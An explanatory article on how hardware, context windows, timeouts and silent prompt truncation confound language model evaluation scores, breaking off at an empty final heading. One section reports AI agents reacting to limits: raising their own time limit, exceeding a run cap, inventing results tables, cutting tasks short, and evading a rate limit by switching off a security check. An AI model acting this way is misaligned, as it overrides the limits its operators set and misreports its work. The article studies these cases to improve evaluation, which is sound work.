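# Confounds from hardware and resource limits in evaluating language model behaviour

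## How a language model is run and scored

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes which piece of text is likely to come next, adds that piece, and repeats. Developers, companies and government institutes evaluate models by sending them questions or tasks and scoring the replies. Some evaluations measure ability, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing a faulty program, and others measure conduct, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests. In both cases the score also depends on the software and hardware used to run the model. A graphics card has a fixed amount of memory, and evaluators usually also limit the length of a reply and the time for a task. If one of these limits changes the score, it can become a confound, an outside factor whose effect readers mistake for a property of the model.

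### From prompt to score

A request starts in the harness, the program that sends the test prompts and collects the results. One example is *Inspect*, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the prompts, each normally with an ideal answer or some guidance for grading. The solver produces an answer, using a single call to the model or a long series of calls, and the scorer grades it.

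The harness passes each prompt to the serving software, which loads the model and answers requests. Anyone can install serving programs such as Ollama, llama.cpp and vLLM. A model run this way, on hardware the evaluator controls, is called a local model. Inspect can also send prompts over the network to hosted models, which more than 20 providers run on their own machines with their own settings.

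Serving software loads a build, which is one stored version of the model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training). A model often exists in many builds. The original commonly uses 16 bits for each weight, and other people publish copies with about 4 bits, which take less memory but carry rounding error. One such copy is of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024. Its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists the same layers and maximum context as the original, but 4-bit weights in all but one output component, which the conversion skipped. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name "Llama 3.1 8B" in a table of results which build produced them.

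The reply then goes back to the harness for scoring. Where the right answer is a fixed string, the scorer can compare text. Free-form replies need a judge, which is a model or program that gives each one a label such as "correct" or "refusal". One grading function in Inspect's tutorial uses the model under evaluation as its own judge unless the evaluator names another, so on a small machine the same compressed build may both write the answers and mark them. Another scorer in the tutorial, for a mathematics benchmark, searches the reply for a line that begins with "ANSWER:" and marks the reply incorrect if there is none. A model that reasoned soundly but reached its length limit before writing that line therefore gets the same mark as a model that got the sum wrong. The scorer attaches the explanation "No answer." when the line is missing, so an evaluator can tell the two cases apart in the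 logs, but not from the average score.

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, the harness runs it in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment), and the harness returns the output to the model as the next message. This continues until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute, the model must find a string of text hidden in a Linux system, with at most three answers and 30 messages. Evaluators can also limit tokens, time and cost. The commands use the sandbox's memory and processor, which are usually separate from the card that runs the model, so an agent run can exhaust the resources of either one.

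### Tokens, limits and stop reasons

Most of these limits are set in tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, and the model reads and writes only tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the model family, reports a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and an average of 3.94 characters per token in a sample of English.

The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can work with at once. Meta's official model page, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists a window of 128k tokens (exactly 131,072), or roughly half a million characters of English. This is the most that the design supports. The serving software sets the window used during a test, and its default may be much smaller.

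The output cap is the largest number of tokens the model may generate in one reply, often including reasoning hidden from the user. Sample requests on Meta's page set a cap of 512 tokens, about 2,000 characters. That is enough for a demonstration, but an evaluator who used the same cap to test long mathematical proofs would cut most of them short. The context window also limits the reply. If the window is set to 4,096 tokens and the prompt takes up 3,800, at most 296 remain for the reply, even if the cap is higher.

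A timeout is a time limit after which the harness, the serving software or the provider stops the run. Speed therefore affects the result, and a model running on a slow machine can fail a task that it would finish on a faster one with identical text.

When generation ends, the serving software normally records a stop reason. The names differ by supplier. Anthropic's guide to stop reasons has separate entries for a reply that the model finished normally, one that reached the output cap, one that hit a stop sequence (a string the user chose to mark the end), a refusal, and a request to use a tool. IBM includes entries for a time limit, a cancellation by the client and an error. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, has separate stop reasons for the output cap, an overfull context window and limits on the number of turns.

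A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks. Many safety tests mainly measure refusals, but not every system's stop reasons identify them. Strands Agents has different values for a refusal, for content that a safety filter removed, and for generation that a guardrail (a separate policy check) halted. IBM's list has no value for refusal, so "I can't help with that" would presumably count as a natural stop, the same as a full answer. Evaluators then have to identify refusals from the text. An empty reply may come from a filter, a cap or an error, so evaluators have to rule these out before counting it as a refusal.

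### What fills a graphics card

Most people who run a local model use a graphics card, whose memory is fast but limited. The model's weights, which have a fixed size, and the KV cache, which grows, take up most of that memory. Modular's *Calculating GPU memory for serving LLMs* explains that the weights must stay in the card's memory for as long as the model serves requests, and that their size depends mainly on the number of weights and the bits used for each.

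KV stands for key and value. In each layer of a standard model, an operation called attention relates the newest token to every earlier one. It uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key for finding relevant tokens and a value that carries their content. These do not change once the model has computed them, so the serving software keeps them instead of working them out again at every step. The prompt fills the cache first, and each new token of the reply adds an entry. The size follows from a short formula:

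cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Heads are parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer, and head size is the length of each list. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the 8B model 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, 32 attention heads and a model dimension of 4,096, which makes the head size 4,096 / 32 = 128. *CompKV* (2026), a paper on choosing which cache entries to use, lists the same layers, key-value heads and head size for the version of Llama 3.1 8B that follows instructions. At 16 bits a number takes 2 bytes, so each token costs

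2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a GiB is 1,024³ bytes, about 7% more than a GB (one billion bytes). *Memory bandwidth and latency for KV load* (gangmuk, 2025) gives the same figure for Llama 3 8B. The model already saves memory by having four attention heads share each key-value head, which Meta calls grouped-query attention. If all 32 heads kept their own keys and values, a token would take up 512 KiB and a full context window 64 GiB.

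The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize*, a tool that makes compressed builds, lists the size of the weights as 14.96 GiB (about 16 GB) at 16 bits per weight and 4.17 GiB (about 4.5 GB) at an average of 4.46 bits per weight. The totals below are sums for one request at a time.

| Tokens in context | KV cache at 16 bits | Cache plus 16-bit weights | Cache plus 4.46-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
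| 4,096 | 0.5 GiB | 15.5 GiB | 4.7 GiB |
| 32,768 | 4 GiB | 19.0 GiB | 8.2 GiB |
| 131,072 | 16 GiB | 31.0 GiB | 20.2 GiB |

At full length, the cache is larger than the 16-bit weights and almost four times the size of the compressed weights. Compressing the weights doesn't shrink the cache, which has its own precision setting.

These totals are minimums. Sebastian Raschka, whose gallery of model designs lists the cache each needs per token, warns that real use is usually higher because serving software pads its memory blocks and needs working buffers. The gap can be large. In a Hugging Face forum thread titled *Llama 3.1 8b Instruct*, a user expected to need about 32 GB for the full 128k tokens but ran out of memory on an 80 GB card at about 60,000. After an update to the driver and related software, the same user ran all 128k in about 50 GB. Another contributor blamed the attention routine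 that the software had picked. This is one person's account, and nobody in the thread isolated the cause, but neither the model nor the card had changed. Even if a planned context should fit according to the calculation, it still needs a trial run at full length.

Each request in progress also needs its own cache, so a prompt that fits in memory when run alone may not fit in a batch. Evaluators often send many prompts at once to save time, and eight prompts of 32,768 tokens each would need 32 GiB of cache for Llama 3.1 8B.

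The formula covers only standard attention, and many newer models use other designs in some of their layers. Some layers keep only a sliding window of recent tokens, some store keys and values in a compressed joint form, and some replace attention with a fixed-size memory. By Raschka's figures, Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion weights, adds 24 KiB to the cache per token, while Gemma 4 31B adds 850 KiB before its sliding-window layers discard old entries. The number of weights therefore does not reliably predict the size of the cache, and an evaluator has to look up each model's configuration.

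On a card with 16 GiB of memory, the 16-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B leaves about 1 GiB free, enough for some 8,500 tokens before any overhead, or about 6% of the model's context window. That build does not fit on a card with 8 GiB, but the 4.46-bit build does, with room for about 31,000 tokens. An evaluator with a small card therefore has to compromise, and each compromise can affect the score differently. A shorter context may leave out part of the task. A smaller model or a compressed build fits more easily, but the smaller model is not the one the evaluator set out to test, and the compressed build is not exactly the same model. The remaining option is to keep part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, which preserves both the build and the context but slows generation, often by a great deal, because ordinary memory delivers data far more slowly than the card's own.

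Generation speed can affect scores even when everything fits in the GPU's memory. In llama.cpp's measurements, the 16-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B generated 29 tokens per second, and a compressed build with 4.89 bits per weight generated 72. A reply of 4,000 tokens would therefore take 137 seconds on the 16-bit build and 56 on the compressed one. Under a two-minute timeout, only the compressed build would finish, so compression would appear to have improved the model.

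### What the evaluator can set and see

An evaluator who runs a model locally can set or observe nearly all of this. They choose the build, the serving software, the context window and the output cap, and they can monitor the GPU's memory and read the server's logs during the run. Any setting they do not choose stays at its default. vLLM's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, a recipe for deploying the model, describes several settings as local tuning choices rather than requirements of the model. These include the memory budget, the number of requests and tokens that the software processes together, the reuse of cached prompt beginnings, and an engine timeout. Two groups could follow the recipe with the same build and still run under different limits.

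With a hosted model, the provider makes most of these choices. It picks the hardware, the build and the serving software, decides how many customers' requests to process together, and may place filters before or after the model. It also sets upper limits on context, reply length and time. The evaluator controls the prompt and usually a few generation settings, such as the output cap and the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each token). The provider returns the text, the reason generation stopped and usually a token count. A provider's machines can also run short of memory, but customers see this only indirectly, as errors, delays or lower limits. Unless the provider publishes the details, a customer cannot tell which build produced a reply or whether it is the same one as last month.

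The evaluator controls the harness in both cases, and the harness has its own limits. A recent change log from the UK AI Security Institute records a fix to Inspect after which long replies from Google's Gemini models "no longer stop at the per-request output cap". Anyone who ran a test with long replies before and after that update could have got different scores from the same hosted model, even if Google had changed nothing.

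## When a resource limit is a confound

In a comparison of two models, a confound is anything besides the models themselves that differs between their runs and affects their scores. Suppose an evaluator runs one model on a large graphics card and the other on a small one, and the small card forces a shorter context window that makes the second model get some answers wrong. The card is then a confound, but it would not be if both models had used the same card or if every task had fitted easily on either card.

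Some notation helps to show how much of a difference comes from the confound. Write S(A, r) for the score that model A gets with resources r. An evaluator who tests model A with resources r₁ and model B with resources r₂ observes the difference on the left:

S(A, r₁) − S(B, r₂) = [S(A, r₁) − S(B, r₁)] + [S(B, r₁) − S(B, r₂)]

The first bracket compares the two models with equal resources. The second is the change in B's score when only its resources change. Suppose A scores 60 on the large card and B scores 50 on the small one, but B would have scored 58 on the large card. Of the 10-point gap, 2 points come from the models and 8 from the card. The split may differ if the evaluator compares both models on the small card instead, because a limit can lower one model's score more than another's.

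### Confounds and mediators

A resource shortage can also be a mediator, if the model's own properties cause the shortage that lowers its score. It is a confound if something else determines both the resource and the choice of model. For example, a university laboratory might be able to afford only a GPU with little memory and therefore test only small models, while a company tests large models on large machines. In a table that combines their results, the small models will probably do worse, but they also had less room for context and may have run more slowly. The GPU is a confound here because the laboratory's budget determined both the hardware and the choice of models.

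When a large model and a small one run on the same card, the large one has less memory left for text. As calculated above, the 16-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B leaves only about 1 GiB free on a 16 GiB card. A model with one billion weights would take up about 2 GiB at the same precision and leave about 14 GiB free. If the larger model fails a long task because the text does not fit, free memory is a mediator between the model's size and its failure. Wordiness can have a similar effect, since a model that writes longer replies has more of its text cut off under the same output cap.

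An evaluator should remove a confound, for example by giving both models the same card. If the limit is a mediator, the right choice depends on the question. The evaluator can give the larger model a bigger card to measure what it can do with enough memory, or keep it on the small card to measure what a user with that card would get. Either test is sound if the evaluator reports which one they ran.

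Speed is harder to classify. *ARE* (2025), a paper on a platform for testing agents in simulated environments, treats inference speed as an intrinsic property of a model and server failures as infrastructure problems. To separate speed from decision quality, the platform has a mode in which every action takes one simulated second, however long the model really needed. On time-sensitive tasks, many models did better in this mode than at their real speed, and the gap was smaller for fast models such as Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But a local model's speed also depends on the graphics card and the software build. The same response time can come from long reasoning, which makes time a mediator, or from a slow card that only one of the models had to use, which makes it a confound.

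### Four cases at a limit

A run that ends badly at a limit has four possible explanations. The equipment may have failed for reasons unrelated to the model. The limit may have been decisive, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. The run might have failed even without the limit. Or the limit may have led to provoked behaviour, meaning that the model responded to it by doing something it would not otherwise have done, such as changing the limit or inventing a result.

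*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) gives examples of equipment faults from agent runs of up to eight hours. The scoring program had a default limit of 300 seconds, which was too short for tasks with long compilation or testing phases (one test set takes about two hours), so a correct solution could go unscored. In another case, a job exceeded its memory limit and the operating system ended the largest process, which was the agent program. This is less clearly an equipment fault, since the agent's own commands may have filled the memory, but most users would not expect one heavy command to end the whole session.

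*JevSpawn* (2026), a paper on a system for running agents, reports tests of the same system on several games with and without a 300-second deadline. One of the games was 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles. With up to 108 rounds and no deadline, the average score on 2048 was 1,102. With the deadline, 85% of the runs timed out and the average fell to 125, although the model was the same. Part of the fall comes from the scoring rule, because a run that timed out received zero even if it had already built up a good position.

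Runs can also reach a limit that doesn't change their outcome, as in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in the same test. With 108 rounds, 77% of the Sokoban runs timed out under the deadline, but the average reward without it was only 0.18. If a solved puzzle earns 1 and an unsolved one 0, about 18% of runs succeed when time is unlimited. At least 59% of all runs (77% minus 18%) therefore timed out but would have failed anyway, apart from chance variation between the two series. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for memory, where most of the tasks that crashed under the strictest limit would have failed regardless.

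A limit can provoke behaviour before the model reaches it. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, found that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked its context window and consistently underestimated the space left. According to Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even with plenty of room remaining. Cognition then enabled a one-million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. The shortcuts stopped, although the model had no more usable space than before. Cognition was describing its own product and published no counts.

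A "timeout" entry in a log does not establish that the time limit caused the run to fail. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes shared infrastructure for testing agents, includes a guide for labelling failed runs. A run gets the timeout label if it shows a sign such as lasting to within about 5% of its time budget or stopping in the middle of an action. Labellers add a second label if the unfinished work also contains a bug or a wrong answer. A run with both labels may have failed because of the error, or the agent may have been about to fix it. Some runs pass despite timing out. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) covers Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The grader examined whatever state the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed.

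Some benchmarks classify timeouts by the phase in which they occur. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work with simulated users, treats a timeout during setup or final checking as an infrastructure error and gives no full score. A timeout while the agent is working counts as a failed attempt. This rule is easy to apply and keeps many equipment faults out of the results. But the working phase includes waiting for the simulated user, so a slow simulator can still cause the agent to fail.

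### What equal settings leave unequal

People who read a table of results usually reason like this:

1. Model A scored higher than model B.
2. The evaluator changed only the model.
3. The difference is therefore due to the model.

The first premise holds only if the difference between the scores exceeds the chance variation between runs and the scores count the same thing. Benchmarks differ in how they treat a run that reaches a limit. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, records a timeout even when the agent has already produced a submission file, whereas the Terminal-Bench analysis would have graded the file. An agent that finishes its work but then spends too long checking it may therefore pass under one rule and fail under the other.

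Discarding faulty runs can also affect the first premise. *Benchmarks as Software* removes runs that ended in provider interruptions, sandbox crashes and similar errors, so that they do not count as model failures. These made up roughly 27% of the original runs. Removing them would do no harm if they were spread evenly, but longer runs have more time to hit a fault, so the filter may remove more attempts by slow agents and more attempts at hard tasks. The remaining scores would then come from different mixtures of runs.

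The second premise fails more often than it seems to, because evaluators generally support it by showing that both models had the same settings, such as the card, time limit and output cap. Equal settings do not guarantee equal resources. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that in version 2 of Terminal-Bench, installing software, waiting for the model's server and repeating failed requests all count towards the same time limit as solving the task. When evaluators run several projects on one machine, the shared network connection also slows downloads, which leaves less time for the work. Two models with the same limit can therefore have different amounts of working time, and the difference may depend on how busy a provider was that day. In internal tests for *ARE*, hosted models scored lower in real time, largely because their providers limited the rate of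 requests. The paper omits those results because nobody could reproduce them.

Sometimes the evaluator cannot equalise the settings. *SpecPath* (2026) compares coding agents that receive the same requirements in different forms. Its two agent programs, Mini and OpenHands, have the same time limit, but only Mini has a built-in spending limit, set at 25 US cents. *SpecPath* therefore treats the model's deployment, the agent program, the prompts, the tools, the retry policy and the budget as one configuration, and makes comparisons only within a configuration. This secures its second premise, but it means the paper cannot rank the agents directly.

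Models given equal resources may not use them equally. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which measures agents on reasoning problems with checkable answers, notes that fixed limits "bound the comparison but do not equalize realized compute". One agent may stop early while another makes many more requests. In that study, though, the time limit seems to have mattered little. The researchers rescored completed runs as if the time limit had been lower, trying 17 limits of up to 9,300 seconds. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, at least one lower limit preserved 99% or more of the original accuracy, so most combinations had some time to spare. This method cannot show how an agent would have acted if it had known about a tighter limit.

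By contrast, *Benchmarks as Software* reports more timeouts than wrong answers on Terminal-Bench for the weakest agents, including the agent program terminus-2 with Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 or GPT 5.4 mini. Their low scores mostly reflect unfinished tasks. Outcome counts alone don't show whether the models took too many steps or their servers were slow. If the models took too many steps, the second premise holds and the difference is due to the model, but only at that time limit. If the servers were slow, the premise is false.

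### Economy as part of ability

Some evaluators would object that using resources well is part of ability, so a model that runs out of time has failed. This objection has considerable merit, since programmers work to deadlines, customers pay for computing time, and an agent that fills the memory with unnecessary software may do the same in ordinary use. *TML-Bench* deliberately gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds for the same task, on the grounds that producing a quick first solution and improving it step by step are different capabilities. Anthropic likewise considers it legitimate to test for lean solutions under tight memory or heavier ones under generous memory, provided the evaluator reports the limit.

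The argument works best when the model can find out what the limit is. An agent can't plan around a deadline it doesn't know about, so if it fails, the cause may be bad luck rather than bad planning. *AgentTime* (2026) tests time management as a separate ability. It removed the benchmarks' own time limits, asked each agent to work for a stated duration, and gave the agent a clock to consult. The requested durations for Terminal-Bench tasks ranged from 4 minutes to 8.3 hours. This design lets an evaluator measure whether an agent solves the task separately from whether it keeps to the requested time.

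For a resource limit to be a fair test, any shortage must also result from the model's choices. *TML-Bench* measures real time from the start of the run, which includes time taken by the model's server. An efficient agent on a slow server may therefore do worse than an inefficient one on a fast server. Efficiency is a reasonable thing to include in a coding score, but a time limit measures it properly only if the hardware runs at a similar speed for every model.

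The objection is much weaker for a refusal rate, because a model that runs out of time has not refused. Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous requests, refuses 60 and begins to comply with 40, but a timeout stops 20 of those 40 before they contain anything harmful. Counting harmful answers gives a harmful-answer rate of 20% instead of 40%. Dropping the unfinished runs gives a refusal rate of 75% (60 out of 80) instead of 60%, and treating every harmless outcome as a refusal gives 80%. All three methods make the model look safer than it is. Timeouts bias the results in this direction because refusals are usually short, while detailed harmful answers take longer and are more likely to reach the limit.

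Speed and cost do matter when the safety question is instead whether an agent can complete a harmful task within an attacker's time and budget. Such a test measures dangerous ability, and a slow agent is less useful to the attacker. But the evaluator then has to choose a limit that fits the attacker's resources, which may be much larger than the test laboratory's.

### When the model acts on the limit

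Behaviour provoked by a resource limit is harder to attribute to either the model or the equipment. A well-known example comes from *The AI Scientist* (2024), a paper on a system that Sakana AI built with university researchers to automate machine-learning research, including editing and running the code for experiments. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a later account from members of the team, in which the system raised the limit from two hours to four after one run reached it.

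The time limit prompted this edit. On a faster machine, the experiment might have finished, and nobody would have seen the behaviour. But the system could also have shortened the experiment or reported that it was incomplete, so the edit is attributable to the model and the program around it.

It is less certain how serious the action was. The system's job included editing experiment code, and the account by Dharna and colleagues mentions no instruction against changing the limit. It also describes a controlled sandbox, whereas the original paper says that the code had "minimal direct sandboxing". An agent that changes a number in a file it has permission to edit has not necessarily broken a rule. The instruction was clearer in a more recent case. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), the prompt allowed Anthropic's coding agent Claude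 Code up to 20 runs, but the agent exceeded that limit in one experiment. The paper attributes this to the agent prioritising performance over the cap. This is a single anecdote, and nothing in the software enforced the cap.

The same 2024 paper describes a case of invented results. An early prompt told the system always to include ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Because computing power was limited, the system did not always run them, and it sometimes made up a whole table of results. The shortage and the prompt together led to the failure. The researchers fixed it without adding computing power, by instructing the system to report only what it had observed.

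*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied such responses by giving agents ordinary tasks and running each task with and without simulated errors. One of the seven scenarios was a rate limit, in which a website returned the error code for too many requests. Across all scenarios, 1,244 of 1,920 runs with errors (65%) contained at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity. A language model labelled the actions, and the researchers checked its labels against experts. After hitting the rate limit, one agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser, switched off a security check, and finally sent the site's owner an unrequested email asking for the file.

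For a rate of provoked behaviour, it helps to separate two factors:

share of runs with the behaviour = share of runs that meet the limit × share of those runs in which the model responds that way

Suppose a model extends the time limit in 10% of the runs that reach it. On a slow machine where half of all runs reach the limit, the behaviour appears in 5% of runs. On a fast machine where one run in 50 reaches it, the behaviour appears in 0.2%. The model looks 25 times better behaved on the faster machine, even though it responds to the limit in the same way. An evaluator who wants to compare two models should report how often each extends the limit among the runs that reach it, and should ensure that both reach the same limit on the same tasks.

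Even the second factor depends on more than the model's weights. Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 in the rate-limit scenario 18 times with each of four agent programs. They counted attempts to get around access restrictions in 2 runs with OpenAI's Codex and 17 with HAL Generalist Agent. The samples are small and the programs offer different tools, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

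### The weights or the deployment

Suppose an evaluator tests the same model weights on 100 multi-step harmful tasks, once on a GPU with 16 GB of memory and once on a GPU with 80 GB. The model completes 12 tasks on the smaller GPU, where it often runs out of memory for context, and 31 on the larger one. The evaluator then has to decide which score to attribute to the model.

Neither score is enough by itself to evaluate the weights, because the weights determine a score for every set of resources and the evaluator has measured only two. A company deciding whether to publish the weights should give more attention to the 31, since anyone who downloads them can use a larger card. For a deployment, such as an assistant that a clinic runs on its own 16 GB machine, the 12 is the relevant score until the clinic buys a better card.

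In ability evaluations, it is a useful approximation to treat the score a model would get without resource limits as its true score. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* treats results without the usual time and memory limits as an upper bound on performance, and reports that relaxing the limits raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by 5 to 10 percentage points. But every machine has limits, and in safety evaluations more resources need not always move the score in the same direction. A card with more memory may let the model finish more harmful tasks, but it may also leave room for instructions that a shorter context would have cut off, or remove the shortage that led the model to break a rule.

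*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research and practice, argues that people usually evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems, and that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. In a test of a whole deployment, the hardware, time limit and agent program can be part of what the score describes. The same score is misleading if a reader takes it as a ranking of the models alone.

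## Input that never reaches the model

When a prompt is longer than the context window, the software rejects or shortens it, and many programs shorten it without telling the sender. The evaluator's records then show a prompt that the model never received in full. If the reply breaks a safety instruction, the transcript looks the same whether the model disregarded the instruction or the software removed it.

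### Ways of handling an overlong prompt

When a prompt is too long for the context window, the safest policy for an evaluation is to return an error, because an error is hard to mistake for a reply unless the harness records it as an empty answer. Recent versions of llama.cpp's server return an error message that suggests enlarging the window or turning on a setting that discards old text. An older version shortened the prompt instead. It cut overlong prompts by half, according to prfd's proposed change to the server's code, *server : avoid breaking KV cache when prompt >= n_ctx*, so a prompt that was slightly too long could lose far more than the excess.

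Other programs remove text from the start of the prompt. One setting in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, deletes the leftmost tokens of any prompt above a limit, which is 2,048 tokens by default. This keeps the latest question, but the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) normally comes at the start, so it is deleted first.

Chat software often removes whole messages instead. *Build the Chat Prompt*, a documentation page for the chat library kani, describes a default that always includes the system prompt and then adds as many messages as fit, favouring later ones. The model may therefore receive the developer's instructions but not a rule that the user stated early in the conversation.

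A program can also choose which text to remove based on content. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an automatic mode in the company's hosted service that splits the supplied documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance, and drops the least relevant until the prompt fits. This mode never drops the last few messages, and it returns an error if the text still doesn't fit. It works well for a question that one passage can answer. But if the question is how many times a contract mentions a penalty, the model may count correctly in the chunks it received and still give the wrong total.

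The remaining policies are to cut the middle and keep both ends, or to replace old text with a summary, which developers call compaction.

### Ollama's two cuts

Ollama can shorten a prompt in two places, one of which is the code that handles chats. In version 0.5.13, from early 2025, this code starts with the latest message and adds older ones until the next would overflow the context window. It drops the rest and records this only at debug level, which the server's log leaves out by default. According to a comment in the code, it keeps the latest message and all system messages.

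The code does not always work as promised. At each step it considers one message and collects the system messages before it, but not that message itself. If a conversation consists of one system message and one user message, as is common in evaluations, and the two are too long together, the code considers the system message and drops it. Suppose the system message contains 500 tokens of safety instructions and the user message has 3,800 tokens. Together they exceed a 4,096-token window by 204 tokens, but the server removes all 500 tokens of instructions and passes on only the user message. Ollama may have corrected the code since.

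If the text is still too long after this step, the program that runs the model cuts it by tokens. In the same version, Ollama's code keeps the first few tokens and as much of the end as fits, and removes the rest. So little remains at the start that the effect is a cut from the front. This time the program writes a warning to the server's log. A log from October 2025, which a user posted in the discussion *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, has the same warning under version 0.12.5. Ollama cut the prompt from 4,339 tokens to 4,096 and kept the first four. The user had set a maximum of 8,192 tokens in RagFlow, a program for answering questions from documents, but Ollama was still using its default window. The user blamed the lost instruction for the model's invented answers, which is plausible but is only one person's diagnosis.

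FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a lesson in a course on Ollama, says the software gives no warning at the default log level. In version 0.5.13, that is true of dropped messages but not of truncation by tokens. The difference may matter little in practice, because a harness usually reads the reply and not the server's log. The reply format in Ollama's *api* (2025), for version 0.12.0, includes the number of prompt tokens the server processed and the reason generation stopped, but no field that reports a shortened prompt. An evaluator can still compare the token count with the length of the prompt.

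Newer versions give the sender some control. The Go package reference at pkg.go.dev lists two request options, "truncate" for prompts that are too long and "shift" for conversations that reach the limit. Both are on by default, according to a copy of the documentation at Mintlify. Turning them off should produce an error instead of a shortened prompt.

The "shift" option matters even for a prompt that fits. When the prompt and reply together fill the window, Ollama deletes the oldest half of the history, apart from a few tokens at the start, according to another entry at pkg.go.dev. In the earlier example of a 3,800-token prompt in a 4,096-token window, this happens after 296 tokens of reply and removes about 2,000 tokens from near the start of the prompt. If the deleted text includes the instructions, the model may follow them in the first paragraph of its reply and break them in the fifth.

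These cuts can distort a comparison between local and hosted models. *Long prompts and/or system prompts being clipped or ignored when using chat_ollama* (mark-andrews, January 2025) describes a problem with ellmer, a package for using language models from the programming language R. Under Ollama, long prompts seemed to lose text and system prompts seemed to have no effect, but the same package worked with OpenAI's hosted models. Someone who saw only the replies could have concluded that local models are bad at following instructions.

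### Default windows

In February 2026, the documentation of Ollama gave default windows that depend on the memory of the graphics card:

| Graphics memory | Default window |
|---|---|
| Under 24 GiB | 4k tokens |
| 24 to 48 GiB | 32k tokens |
| 48 GiB or more | 256k tokens |

Under this rule, two laboratories can run the same build with the same command and test the model on different input. On a 24 GiB card, the model receives all of an 8,200-token prompt, but on a 16 GiB card it receives only about half. This can happen even when the smaller card has enough memory for the whole prompt. The 4.46-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B described earlier would fit on an 8 GiB card with the full prompt, but the default window would still truncate the prompt.

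The same documentation recommends a context window of at least 64,000 tokens for agents, web search and coding tools, about 16 times the smallest default. Models in Ollama's cloud service run at their maximum window unless the user changes it, so moving a test from a laptop to the cloud may change the window as well as the hardware.

Ollama's default context windows are uncertain. In May 2026, its FAQ still gave 4,096 tokens for every graphics card. An evaluator should set the window explicitly rather than rely on the documented defaults. The command "ollama ps" then shows the window that the server has allocated to each loaded model.

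Docker Model Runner, another tool for running models locally, has a default context length that depends on the serving software. Docker's *Configuration options* lists 4,096 tokens for llama.cpp and the model's maximum for vLLM, but adds that the actual default varies by model and is usually between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. A researcher who switches from llama.cpp to vLLM for speed may therefore also lengthen the context window many times over and attribute any resulting gain in score to something else. Docker also warns that its "inspect" command displays the longest context the model supports, not the limit in force. An evaluator who copies that number may report 128k tokens for a test that ran with 4,096.

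A small default context length keeps the KV cache small. If the default were always the model's maximum, many models would not load on ordinary computers.

### One prompt under different policies

Suppose a system prompt contains 500 tokens of safety instructions followed by 1,500 of tool descriptions, and that a 6,000-token document and then a 200-token question follow as separate messages. The total is 8,200 tokens and the window holds 4,096, so 4,104 must be removed. The table leaves no space for the reply, and reserving some would make the losses larger.

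| Policy | What the model receives | What it does not receive | Likely false verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Nothing | Everything | Failed the task, if the harness records an empty answer |
| Cut from the front | Last 3,896 tokens of the document; question | Instructions; tool descriptions; first 2,104 tokens of the document | Ignores instructions; cannot use tools |
| Drop the oldest messages, keep the system prompt | Instructions; tool descriptions; question | The whole document | Invents facts |
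| Cut from the middle, keep equal halves | Instructions; tool descriptions; first 48 and last 1,848 tokens of the document; question | 4,104 tokens of the document | Misses or invents facts |
| Replace the document with a 1,000-token summary | Instructions; tool descriptions; summary; question | Any detail that the summary omits | Gets details wrong |

When Ollama cuts by tokens, the result is almost the same as in the second row. Cohere's method would keep the instructions, the tool descriptions and the question, and fill the remaining 1,896 tokens with the highest-ranked passages.

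Some verdicts in the last column are more wrong than others. A model that never received the tool descriptions could not have used the tools correctly, so its failure is no evidence of how well it can use them. But a model that never received the document could have said that it had nothing to read. If it answered confidently anyway, it has a real fault, but the evaluator would be wrong to record that fault as poor reading comprehension.

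Truncation can also make a model look safer. Some attacks hide a harmful request in a very long prompt, for example by placing it before thousands of tokens of other text. If the server cuts the start of the prompt, it removes the request, and the model's harmless reply is scored as resistance to the attack. If the cut instead removes a safety instruction but leaves the request, the model can look less safe. Because the error can go in either direction, an evaluator cannot correct for truncation by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

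### Truncation in published research

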